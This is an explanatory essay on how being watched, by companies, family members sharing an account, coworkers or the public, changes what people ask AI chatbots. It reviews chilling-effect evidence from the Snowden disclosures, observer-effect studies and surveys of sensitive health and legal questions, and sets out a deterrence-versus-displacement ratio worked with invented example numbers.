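# How being watched changes what people ask AI to do

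## What it means for AI use to be observed

An observed deployment is an AI system set up so that people other than the user can see what the user asks of it or how much the user relies on it. Examples include a chatbot login that a family shares, an assistant that answers staff in a company's open chat channels, and Grok, the chatbot that users of the social network X can question in public replies. This visibility might suppress misuse, meaning requests for help in harming others or breaking the law. It might also suppress legitimate sensitive requests, meaning lawful requests that the user would not want certain people to see, such as questions about health, law, money or a weakness at work.

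Suppose a man finds blood in his urine and wants to ask an AI system what it could mean. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, and that over 40 million people ask ChatGPT about it every day. Who can read the man's question depends on where he types it.

When someone asks a question about urine in his own ChatGPT account, no other user can see it, but OpenAI can. The company allows authorised staff and contractors to open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also looks for users who are planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that a small team reviews those chats and can ban the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company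 notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. A question about urine will not trigger any of this. Still, a court could demand the record, because chatbot conversations lack the legal protection that conversations with a clinician have, according to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study on chatbots and mental health.

If someone shares an AI account with his sister and two friends, each of them can open the chat log, the stored record of what a user typed and what the system answered. He may never find out. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of account sharing in South Korea, reports that opening someone else's conversation often leaves no trace and sends no notification.

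If the man asks his question in a company channel, his colleagues can read it. On the workplace messaging service Slack, a "public" channel is open to everyone in the company's workspace, and *What to post where in Slack* (Haughey, 2018) presents the fact that anyone there can search it later as an advantage. Contractors with guest access can read the public channels that the company opens to them. A private channel is limited to invited members, and a direct message to its participants. If he instead asks Grok in a public post, anyone online can read the question next to his username.

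### What differs between settings

The watcher may be a company, a sibling, a manager, a state or a crowd of strangers, and people hide different things from each. Some of the Koreans whom Song and colleagues interviewed preferred sharing an account with strangers to sharing one with friends, who made them self-conscious. Part of the reason is that a stranger cannot easily connect a question with a person, so it also matters whether the user's name is attached. An anonymous user can still have a large audience. On the French government website described in *compar:IA* (2026), people compare chatbots without creating an account, and the operators may publish every prompt.

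It also matters whether users believe they are being watched, because they can respond only to that belief, whether or not it is correct. Many people are unsure what to believe. The users in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), who turned to general chatbots for mental health support, often didn't know what companies did with their data, or had resigned themselves to not knowing.

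A watcher may respond with anything from teasing to dismissal or a police report. The watcher may see the content of requests or only the amount of use. Under OpenAI's parental controls, for instance, parents can link their account to a teenager's and change its settings, but they cannot read the conversations. An employer may similarly know only how often an employee opens an AI tool. This would not reveal any symptoms the employee asked about, but it could still discourage someone who fears looking dependent on AI.

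### How people respond

The observer effect is a change in behaviour caused by being watched or believing that one is watched. Many writers call it the Hawthorne effect, after lighting experiments in the 1920s at a factory in Illinois. The famous claim that output rose whatever the experimenters did to the lights turned out to be false, so evidence for an observer effect has to come from other studies. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) cites his own research on people who knew researchers were monitoring their social media. Some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language.

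With an AI system, a person who expects to be seen has six main options, and can combine several of them:

- Not asking. One of the Korean account sharers wanted a fortune reading based on a birthdate, thought about who else used the account, and dropped the idea.
- Asking for something else. The man with the symptom might ask for general advice on kidney health. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that watched people fall silent less often than they shift towards what is socially acceptable.
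- Wording the request more vaguely. The students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described replacing details with placeholders, inventing false ones or making them more general. Only three of them mentioned such methods before the study; afterwards all of them did, so this response depends partly on knowing how.
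- Moving to another channel. Some interviewees in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used temporary chats, or a service that required no account. (A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.)
- Deleting the traces afterwards. This works well against a housemate and less well against a court, since OpenAI can keep deleted chats beyond the usual 30 days for security or legal reasons.
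- Asking in order to be seen. One account sharer polished the English in a request for conversation practice, knowing that the others might read it.

Many people take no privacy precautions when they use AI. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, eleven participants took none because they trusted the company, thought precautions were futile or were glad to contribute their data, while ten withheld or disguised details about their mental health.

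Deterrence here means that a person does not make a request at all because others would see it. A chilling effect is the harmful form of deterrence, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched, judged or punished. Displacement means making the request anyway, through a channel that fewer people can see. Performance for an audience means making or wording a request because others will see it. These are all changes in behaviour, whereas selection is a difference between two channels that arises because different people, or different chats, end up in them.

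### Why a cleaner public channel proves little

People choose which AI conversations to publish, so a low rate of violations among published conversations may reflect that choice rather than good behaviour. *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, an article by Aharon on the website of the security company Knostic, reports no policy violation in 99.06% of 13,455 conversations that users had voluntarily published through tools such as ShareGPT. It concludes that people behave responsibly when others can see their AI use, and that transparency therefore works as a safety mechanism.

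The figure does not support that conclusion. A user can hold a conversation in private and decide only later to publish it, so an audience may not have influenced what the user typed. If ten of 1,000 private chats are misuse and users publish fifty of the other 990, the published set contains no misuse, even though no one typed anything differently because of an audience. *ShareChat* (2025), a much larger collection of published conversations, comes with a warning that people who share a chat have probably picked one they consider appropriate or valuable. Aharon's study also has no private comparison group, and it acknowledges that private conversations could look different.

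Users of the French site, by contrast, can know before they type that their prompts may become public. *compar:IA* reports that its data probably contain too few sensitive and work-related requests, since users are often reluctant to submit them. That sounds much more like an observer effect, but users may have either dropped those requests or made them elsewhere. A lawyer who keeps a client's contract off a government website may paste it into a private chatbot instead, and the site's data can't show this because the site collects no information about its users.

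The same ambiguity applies to misuse. If harmful requests disappear from a visible channel, visibility has prevented misuse only by people who gave up, and others may have gone elsewhere or never used that channel.

### The trade-off as a formula

How much legitimate use does visibility cost for each act of misuse that it prevents? A simple ratio gives the answer:

Legitimate requests lost per misuse request prevented = s·d_s·(1 − r_s) / [m·d_m·(1 − r_m)]

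Of all the requests people would make if nobody were watching, s is the share that are legitimate but sensitive, and m is the share that are misuse. The two d terms are the fractions of each that leave the channel once it becomes visible. The two r terms are the fractions of those departing requests that people make elsewhere. Multiplying by 1 − r removes the displaced requests and leaves only the deterred ones.

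The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The table uses s = 10%, d_s = 20%, m = 0.5% and d_m = 40%. Half of the legitimate requests that leave reappear elsewhere (r_s = 50%), and the table shows two values of r_m, the same rate for misuse.

| Invented example: 10,000 requests | Legitimate sensitive (r_s = 50%) | Misuse (r_m = 50%) | Misuse (r_m = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
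| With nobody watching | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Leave the visible channel | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Reappear elsewhere | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Disappear altogether | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Legitimate requests lost per misuse request prevented | | 10 | 50 |

In this example, visibility drives off misuse at twice the rate of legitimate requests, but legitimate requests lost still outnumber misuse requests prevented by ten to one, because sensitive but lawful questions are twenty times as common as misuse. Raising r_m from 50% to 90% increases that ratio to fifty to one. Someone looking only at the visible channel would not notice the change, because 20 misuse requests leave it in both cases.

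Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, solved a related problem for courts. In this model, some people can do something harmful and others can do something benign, and a court that accepts weaker evidence punishes more people in both groups. The best standard of proof balances two quantities. One is the net gain from deterring one more harmful act, multiplied by the number of people on the verge of committing it. The other is the benefit lost when somebody gives up a benign act, multiplied by the number of people on the verge of giving up, by the rate at which wrongful punishment rises as the standard falls, and by how common benign opportunities are relative to harmful ones. The last factor corresponds to s/m in the ratio above and works in the same direction, so a court should require stronger evidence when benign opportunities are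 more common.

Kaplow's court model includes the value of each act, which the ratio ignores. Losing ten questions about urine may be worth it to stop a violent attack but not to stop a rude joke. The ratio also counts a question as kept even if the user asks it so vaguely that the answer is useless. However, the court model leaves out displacement, since a discouraged person in it does nothing, and the table shows how much displacement can matter.

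Criminologists have tried to measure how often crime prevention projects displace crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of such projects. Researchers looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those instances; in 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread to places or times outside the project. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* counts whole studies instead and reports signs of displacement in 38 of 69 (55%). Part of the gap may come from the counting method, because a study that checks for several forms of displacement needs to find only one. CREST also cautions that many of the study designs are too weak to show that the intervention caused the displacement.

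These figures suggest that displacement is far from inevitable, but they are probably a poor guide to AI use. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career offenders move on while opportunists tend to stop, and a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. An AI user, however, can switch to another chatbot by opening a browser tab. So r_m may be high for determined misuse, while somebody who was only fooling around may well give up. The value of r_s depends on access. The man with the symptom loses little if he has a private account, but perhaps a good deal if the company's assistant is the only one he can use.

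### Which evidence counts for most

Separating an observer effect from selection depends mainly on study design. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, from What Works Growth, describes a five-level scale that reviewers of economic policy use to sort evaluations. Randomised trials are at the top, before-and-after comparisons that also follow an untreated group are in the middle, and simple comparisons of two groups, or of one group before and after, are at the bottom.

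For AI use, the best evidence also comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides whose requests others can see. The two groups then differ only in visibility, apart from chance differences, so selection can't explain the results. Researchers have done this with workers whose evaluator could see their use of AI. The usual weakness is that behaviour in a short paid task may be a poor guide to how people ask a medical question at midnight.

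The next design, a before-and-after comparison, follows one channel across a known change in visibility, as studies of Wikipedia reading did after Edward Snowden disclosed US mass surveillance in 2013. The Maryland scale rates a simple before-and-after comparison no higher than a simple comparison of two groups. It deserves somewhat more credit here because many of the users stay the same and the date of the change is known, but other events can coincide with that date. The comparison also needs data from before the change. *How we browse* (2021) tracked 31 people who knew that researchers were recording their web browsing. It found no significant change in activity over the study, and only two participants said they had altered their behaviour. Because the recording began after they had agreed to it, the study could detect an effect that wore off but would miss one that lasted throughout.

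Comparisons of two channels are even weaker evidence, because each channel selects for different conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares the published ShareChat conversations with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs from users who opted in. The two datasets differ in how the chats were collected, but also in geography and model version, so visibility would be only one of several explanations for any gap between them.

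Interviews and surveys rank last for proving a cause, and the Maryland scale has no level for interviews. But they are the best source on which of the six responses people choose, and why, because a question that somebody decided not to ask leaves no record. The answers can be hard to interpret. In survey data that *PrivacySIM* (2026) reanalyses, people who run a language model on their own computer report sharing most kinds of personal information more often than other chatbot users do. Perhaps they share more because no company can read what they type, or perhaps people with a lot of personal material to process are more likely to install their own model.

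## Wikipedia reading and web searches after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described mass collection of telephone records and PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

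In June 2013, the public learned more about surveillance that had already been going on for years. Because the news broke on a known date and there are public data on what people look up on Wikipedia and Google, researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people read less about terrorism on English-language Wikipedia after the disclosures. Analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security use a list of keywords to monitor social media. Penney found matching Wikipedia articles for 48 of the keywords listed under "terrorism", from "dirty bomb" and "Taliban" to "Nigeria" and "nationalism". Readers opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to get into trouble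 if the government found out they had read about each topic, and how likely they would be to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The ratings averaged 1.95 for trouble and 2.62 for avoidance.

The method is an interrupted time series, a run of measurements that some event divides in two. The researcher fits one straight line to the measurements before the event and another to those after it. The first line, continued past the event, serves as an estimate of what would have happened without it. A single equation describes both lines:

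Views in month t = β0 + β1·t + β2·A + β3·M + error

t counts the months of the study, A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and M counts the months since the disclosures. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the monthly trend before June 2013, β2 is the immediate jump or drop in that month, and β3 is the change in the monthly trend. If the scare wore off, there would be a drop followed by a steeper upward trend, but if it lasted, the trend would stay flat or fall.

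The table shows Penney's results for the terrorism articles and for three comparison groups. The trend after June 2013 is β1 plus β3.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | 34% | +47,000 views | +12,000 views |
| The same without "Hamas" | 24% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| The 30 rated most sensitive | 26% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
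| 23 on domestic security | 19% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

Monthly views of the "Hamas" article rose from a usual level of about 72,000 to 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during two wars in Gaza. The second peak came one month before the end of the data and pulls the later trend line upwards, so Penney had good reason to leave the article out. However, the claim of a long-term decline depends on excluding it. With "Hamas" included, reading went on rising after the initial drop, and the change in trend was not statistically significant.

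The estimated effect of surveillance on the most sensitive articles depends on what their 26% drop in views is compared with. English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month, which leaves a difference of 11 percentage points. The difference is 24 points when the comparison is with infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge" and "Airport", but only 7 points when it is with domestic security articles, such as "Coast guard" and "Border Patrol". Penney describes the drop in the security articles as statistically insignificant, although the table marks it as significant (p = 0.010). That drop is no longer significant after Penney corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, while the drop in the terrorism articles stays at 25%.

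If fear of surveillance caused the drop, the most sensitive articles should have lost far more readers than the others. Subtracting the 30 most sensitive articles from the group of 47 leaves 17, including "Iraq", "Nigeria" and "nationalism". Combined views of these 17 fell by 22 to 23%, almost as much as views of the 30, which include "car bomb". Fear of the NSA does not easily explain why people would read less about Nigeria.

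School holidays may be part of the explanation, since students look up countries for their coursework and the equation does not adjust for the season. Summer months make up three of the 17 months before the disclosures but six of the 15 from June 2013 onwards. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have contributed, since reading about terrorism probably rose that spring and would have subsided anyway. The Wikipedia figures are consistent with a chilling effect, but they do not separate it well from other possible causes.

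### Google searches in eleven countries

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tested directly whether riskier topics lost more traffic. They collected weekly figures for 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners (Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Korea). Some terms came from the Homeland Security list. People at a shared office for start-ups in Massachusetts suggested others that would be embarrassing to search for but of no interest to the security services. The rest were Google's 50 top searches of the year, which served as a rough control group.

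Almost 6,000 online workers then rated one term each. On a scale from 1 to 5, they judged how likely the term was to get them into trouble with the US government, an employer, a family member or a close friend. "Pipe bomb" averaged 4 for trouble with the government, and "suicide" averaged 2.68 for trouble with a friend. Most ratings were much lower. The average for government trouble was about 1.55, so even "small pox", at 1.79, counted as riskier than average.

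The statistical model estimated how searches for sensitive terms changed after 6 June relative to less sensitive ones, allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and anything that affected all searches in a given week. Google reports search volume as an index from 0 to 100, which averaged about 13 in these data. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by 2.1 points relative to the others, with falls of 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall fall as roughly 10%, while Penney cites 5% for the same research.

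Searches for terms that raters considered more likely than average to cause trouble with a friend fell by half a point outside the United States but did not fall measurably within it. Americans therefore seem to have cut back mainly on searches that might interest the government, while people elsewhere also cut back on some that were merely personal. The two kinds of search overlap, since raters often considered the same terms risky with both a friend and the government (the correlation between the ratings was 0.64).

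To check their result, Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 with the same June date and found no effect, which makes an ordinary seasonal pattern unlikely. When they narrowed the window to five weeks either side of the disclosures, they still found a fall of similar size in the United States and a smaller, less certain one elsewhere.

They also controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA, but that number was the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it could not account for a difference between sensitive terms and the rest. The estimates with and without the control are identical to the third decimal place.

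The control terms pose a more serious problem. Google's top searches of 2013 include "royal baby", "government shutdown" and "ios 7", which all became popular after 6 June because of events after that date. Searches like these had low sensitivity ratings, so their rise exaggerates the fall in searches for sensitive terms. The test on 2012 data would not reveal the problem, because hardly anyone was searching for iOS 7 in 2012. The narrow window does not remove it either, because Apple presented iOS 7 on 10 June. However, rising control terms can't be the whole explanation, because searches for the riskier terms also declined in the raw figures.

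Some people may have searched elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker point out that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, still had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. That could still be enough to account for the missing searches. If risky terms made up 1% of Google searches, a 10% fall in them would amount to only 0.1% of all searches. (The 1% is an invented figure, since Google publishes no absolute numbers.) Neither the Google study nor the Wikipedia study can therefore distinguish people who stopped looking from people who looked elsewhere.

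### Facebook posts before and after joining a study

Both studies follow totals, so they cannot show how any individual reacted. *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) followed the same people before and after they came under observation. US office workers joined a research project in 2018 and gave the researchers access to their Facebook accounts, including all their past posts. The posts from before enrolment covered 82 months on average, while *How we browse* lacked an equivalent record for web browsing. The main analysis covers the 316 participants with at least 60 days of data after enrolment.

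The researchers used participants' old posts to predict their new ones. Single users post too irregularly to forecast well, so the researchers sorted people into five groups by personality, cognitive ability and wellbeing, and made a forecast for each group. They used an ARIMA model, which projects a series forward from its own past values, trends and seasonal swings. They estimated the observer effect as the difference between what each group was expected to post and what it actually posted.

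Two of the five groups posted less often than expected in the first two weeks, by 44% and 26%, and then drifted back towards normal. Two others posted more than expected from the beginning, and exceeded the forecast by 17% and 24% over 100 days. The fifth began with unusually short posts and became more active later. Averaging the groups together would have cancelled out some of these changes.

People also changed what they wrote about. Most groups used "I" and "me" less, which Saha and colleagues interpret as a sign that they shared fewer intimate details. The group they describe as positive and friendly swore less, expressed more positive emotion and mentioned work less often. The researchers had recruited participants through their workplaces, so this group may have avoided mentioning work as a precaution.

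The study had no control group, because enrolling one would have meant observing it too. Instead, the researchers treated 150 random earlier dates as if they were enrolment dates and looked for similar changes. Three groups showed none, one showed a significant change on one date, and another on two. Ordinary fluctuation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but events in 2018 could still have affected the results. In March 2018, in the middle of enrolment, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal could explain why some people posted less, but is unlikely to explain why others posted more. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to the monitoring, and people who object strongly to surveillance presumably stayed away.

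### How long the effect lasted

The studies differ on how long the changes lasted. Penney's preferred analysis shows reading about terrorism still declining 14 months after the disclosures. The Google data show no clear recovery by December 2013, when they end. But Penney also describes a study in which Sören Preibusch applied the same before-and-after design to Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that the initial changes faded quickly. The two Facebook groups that went quiet were close to normal again after two weeks.

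Public attention also faded. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* reports that searches about the NSA rose sharply after the leaks and soon began to fall, although they settled at roughly twice their earlier level. If fear of surveillance had followed public attention, people should have avoided sensitive topics most in the summer of 2013 and less afterwards. A decline that continues through 2014 does not fit this pattern well. Further disclosures may have kept the fear alive, but waning interest in terrorism would produce the same decline.

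Other results are weaker still. In a laboratory experiment that Penney cites, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform, though participants had chosen whether to accept that risk. The Google findings also changed between versions. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes a small decrease in the United States and none in other countries in an early version. The 2015 version reports a decrease in both. The post also called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

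Together, these studies make it likely that the disclosures had a modest, immediate chilling effect, at least on searches in the United States. There is much less evidence that the effect lasted more than a few months.

### Fear of the law or fear of standing out

The Wikipedia study is based on the idea that people avoid lawful activities because they fear that the state might hold those activities against them. Penney's later work, *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that this explanation is incomplete. Surveillance leaves people unsure what is safe, so they tend to follow social norms. They may then avoid whatever seems odd or disreputable, even where no law is involved.

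Fear of punishment alone does not explain some of the findings well. Penney's raters were more inclined to avoid a topic under surveillance than to believe it would get them into trouble. In the Google data, people outside the United States cut back on searches that might embarrass them in front of a friend, although the NSA had no obvious reason to reveal those searches to their friends. Marthews and Tucker suggest that this was an instinctive reaction to learning that searches are not private, but they caution that ten countries are too few to test the idea properly.

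However, Americans did not measurably reduce their embarrassing searches, which they might have done if conformity were the main mechanism. On Facebook, one group swore less and sounded more cheerful once they were being observed, as the conformity theory predicts. Another group, which the researchers call curious and adventurous, swore more and expressed more anger. Some people conform when watched and others resist, and the proportions probably depend on who is watching.

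### From page views to prompts

The Wikipedia and Google studies mostly measure legitimate use. Reading an encyclopaedia article about car bombs is lawful, and readers with violent intentions would be too few to detect among millions of views. The studies give rough estimates of d_s in the previous section's ratio (the share of legitimate sensitive requests that leave a watched channel), but almost no information about misuse.

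A chatbot user has more to lose from being watched than a Wikipedia reader. The man with blood in his urine could read Wikipedia's article on the symptom and reveal only the topic, but to get a useful answer from a chatbot he might mention his age, his medication and how long he had put off seeing a doctor. A prompt may also reveal why someone wants to know, which usually determines whether a question about explosives looks suspicious or innocent. Saha adds that one person's search history never turns up in another person's searches, while a private conversation that a company uses for training could, in theory, surface in somebody else's chat. The same amount of fear might therefore suppress more chatbot requests than page views, but this is only a guess, because explaining a harmless purpose might reassure some users.

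The effect is harder to measure for chatbots. In June 2013, people in many countries learned on the same day that the state could see what they did online. Chatbot users may worry about the authorities too, but they usually learn about monitoring piecemeal, from privacy policies, court cases and news about individual companies, so there is often no single date for a before-and-after comparison. Even with such a date, outsiders would need data like Wikipedia's public view counts, and AI companies do not publish monthly totals for individual topics.

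Counting requests by topic would also miss part of the change. A Wikipedia reader either opens the article on car bombs or does not, but a chatbot user can ask the same question more vaguely or claim to be asking for a friend. The Facebook study is the better model because it compared what people wrote with what they had written before. With users' consent, researchers could compare chat logs from before and after users learned that someone else could read them.

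## Sensitive questions that a court or the public might read

In 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California tested whether people hold back when talking to a machine if they believe a person is listening. They could randomly assign people to each condition, which was impossible in studies of the Snowden disclosures.

### A virtual interviewer with or without a listener

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment led by the social psychologist Gale Lucas. The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads website Craigslist. Each talked to Ellie, an animated woman on a screen, in an interview like a clinic's first interview with a new patient. The conversation moved from small talk to symptoms such as poor sleep. According to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), it also included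 questions such as "What's something you feel guilty about?"

Before the interviews, the researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that artificial intelligence ran Ellie, and the other that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in the next room would see and hear them and choose her replies. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity. In both groups, a hidden operator controlled Ellie in some interviews and software ran her in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of being watched from the effect of believing it.

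In questionnaires afterwards, participants who believed they had talked to a computer scored lower on fear of the interviewer's judgement (16.5 on average, against 18.6) and on impression management, the attempt to look good (56.3 against 59.8). Whether an operator had really been listening made no measurable difference to either score.

These scores measure how people felt about opening up, not what they disclosed. A longer journal version of the study also used the video recordings. Abrams reports that participants showed sadness more intensely when they thought only a computer was present, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. One participant who believed a person was listening complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

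The result is less secure than random assignment would normally make it, because the researchers excluded 85 of the 239 participants before the main comparison. Ellie's operator had found out which story 21 of them had heard, and the other 64 gave the wrong answer afterwards about who had controlled her. Dropping people because of what they came to believe partly undoes the randomisation, since people who believe a story may differ from those who don't. The conference paper also gives a difference of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgement, but its test statistic implies about 0.4.

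Later studies suggest that the listener is only part of the explanation. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), soldiers answered questions about post-traumatic stress on the official post-deployment form, on an anonymous copy of it, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. There were 29 soldiers, according to Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, and they reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Fear for their military record could explain why they admitted less on the official form, but not on the anonymous one. The researchers credit the rapport that the interviewer built.

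Other studies vary who asks the questions. For *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025), 114 people across three experiments answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that such comparisons have found no significant difference in the topics people chose. However, the questions largely determined the topics, so the topics could not have differed much.

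### What people ask chatbots despite their worries

Chatbot users leave a record even when no colleague is nearby. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. In the survey, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and the group considered them more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Most also doubted that their chats would stay private, with agreement averaging 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% a legal question. Because 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% must have both rated such chats as sensitive and discussed their health or wellness.

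The survey included an experiment in which each respondent judged 30 invented cases of somebody obtaining their ChatGPT history, with the details varied at random. Respondents objected more if nobody had told them about the collection, or if names and other identifying details remained in the text. It made no detectable difference whether the chats went to a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency.

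That seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that people hide different things from different watchers, because the respondents were rating hypothetical transfers of data and no topic named in the cases was as legally risky as abortion.

The clearest signs of deterrence appear in questions about abortion, which several states have banned since the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people, most of them women, who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen were comfortable with or neutral about such questions in general. But six of the nine who lived in states with a ban avoided asking a chatbot about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, while two had asked or would ask. The researchers did not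 directly ask their first three interviewees about this. In states where abortion is legal, five of nine had asked or would ask. The other four would not, some of them only because they preferred more reliable sources.

With so few people, these counts prove little. Even if state law made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The reasons people gave are more informative. One woman in Tennessee, which bans abortion, wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it "because I didn't want to share that". Before the interview she had rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10, so a general question about privacy would not have identified her as someone who holds back. Those who did ask had pressing reasons. A woman in Ohio described her symptoms to Google's Gemini during an abortion at home to find out how much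 bleeding was dangerous. Another, in a state with a ban, gave her location to find a clinic for a friend.

The wish to avoid exposure can lead people to confide in a chatbot instead of someone they know, but it can also make them withhold information from the chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about 15 situations in which someone might want advice on health or relationships. One participant had asked a chatbot about sexual orientation while still in the closet. Another, who lives in a religious rural area, would rather discuss a non-binary identity with a chatbot than with anyone nearby. A third liked chatbots but would not mention his gender or sexuality to one because he feared that the government might be tracking transgender people.

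Overall, the LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot in a given situation, though the plausible range runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, and the comparison group had only 13 people. Fear of being watched explains at most part of this difference, since participants also objected that chatbots flatter their users, give wrong answers and lack human experience.

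Asking an AI for advice can be sensitive even when the content of the chat is harmless. Three participants said they would doubt a relationship if their partner used AI for advice about it, and one would end it at once. Anyone with such a partner has a reason to hide the chat.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 people who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Most (the paper's term for 12 to 15 people) took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations, and almost all (16 to 20) said they shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, so the study did not attract people who were especially worried about it. But participants had to have found a chatbot empathic, which probably favoured people who open up easily.

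### Why worried people still ask

Part of the gap between concern and behaviour comes from what the surveys count. Tran and colleagues record that somebody has discussed health, however little that person revealed. Fifteen of the 18 people whom Kaleva and colleagues interviewed had withheld information such as their name or details of their health, and seven asked only general questions. They had acted on their concern, but a survey of topics would not show it. One described a drawback of withholding details, saying that because she put in general information, she got general information back.

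Another part of the gap probably exists because users don't see anyone judging them. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which respondents write down their answers and seal them in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, although they know that somebody will read the answers later. If people hold back because they fear being judged in the moment, a chatbot should feel safe even to users who know that it keeps a record, since any court order or police report would come later. One of the people interviewed by Cao and colleagues found it easier to tell ChatGPT personal things because a computer program gave him no reason to feel embarrassed.

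People may also need the answer. Some participants in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues used chatbots because they could not afford a therapist, and others because they had nobody else to ask. Someone in that position may have to choose between asking a question that will be recorded and getting no help. Precautions can also look pointless, since 15 of Kaleva's 18 interviewees believed the company would keep copies of chats they had deleted.

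Users often misjudge the risk. A few of Cao's interviewees assumed that a chatbot designed to be empathic would protect their data better. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that uncertainty leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. In February 2026 he compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Google could measure the warning's effect by showing it to a random half of Gemini users.

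### People who stayed away

Most of these studies could not have included the people most affected by fear, such as a woman who never opened ChatGPT because she feared prosecution. Kaleva and colleagues accepted only people who had already asked a chatbot about reproductive health, Tran and colleagues only regular ChatGPT users, and Cao and colleagues only people who had found a chatbot empathic.

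A study of chatbot users can greatly underestimate how many people hold back sensitive questions, because it misses those who are too worried to use a chatbot at all. Suppose that 100 people have a sensitive question. Thirty never use a chatbot because they are so worried, and the other 70 use one, but five of them don't ask the question. The study would find that 7% held back (five of 70), but the true figure is 35% (35 of 100).

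Interviewing non-users would help only if researchers also asked for their reasons. Hobbs and colleagues did not limit their survey to chatbot users, and one woman in it had never tried one. She thought AI was useless and was horrified by the idea of using it, reasons unrelated to who might read her questions. Leaving out non-users understates the chilling effect, but counting everyone like her as deterred would exaggerate it.

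### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

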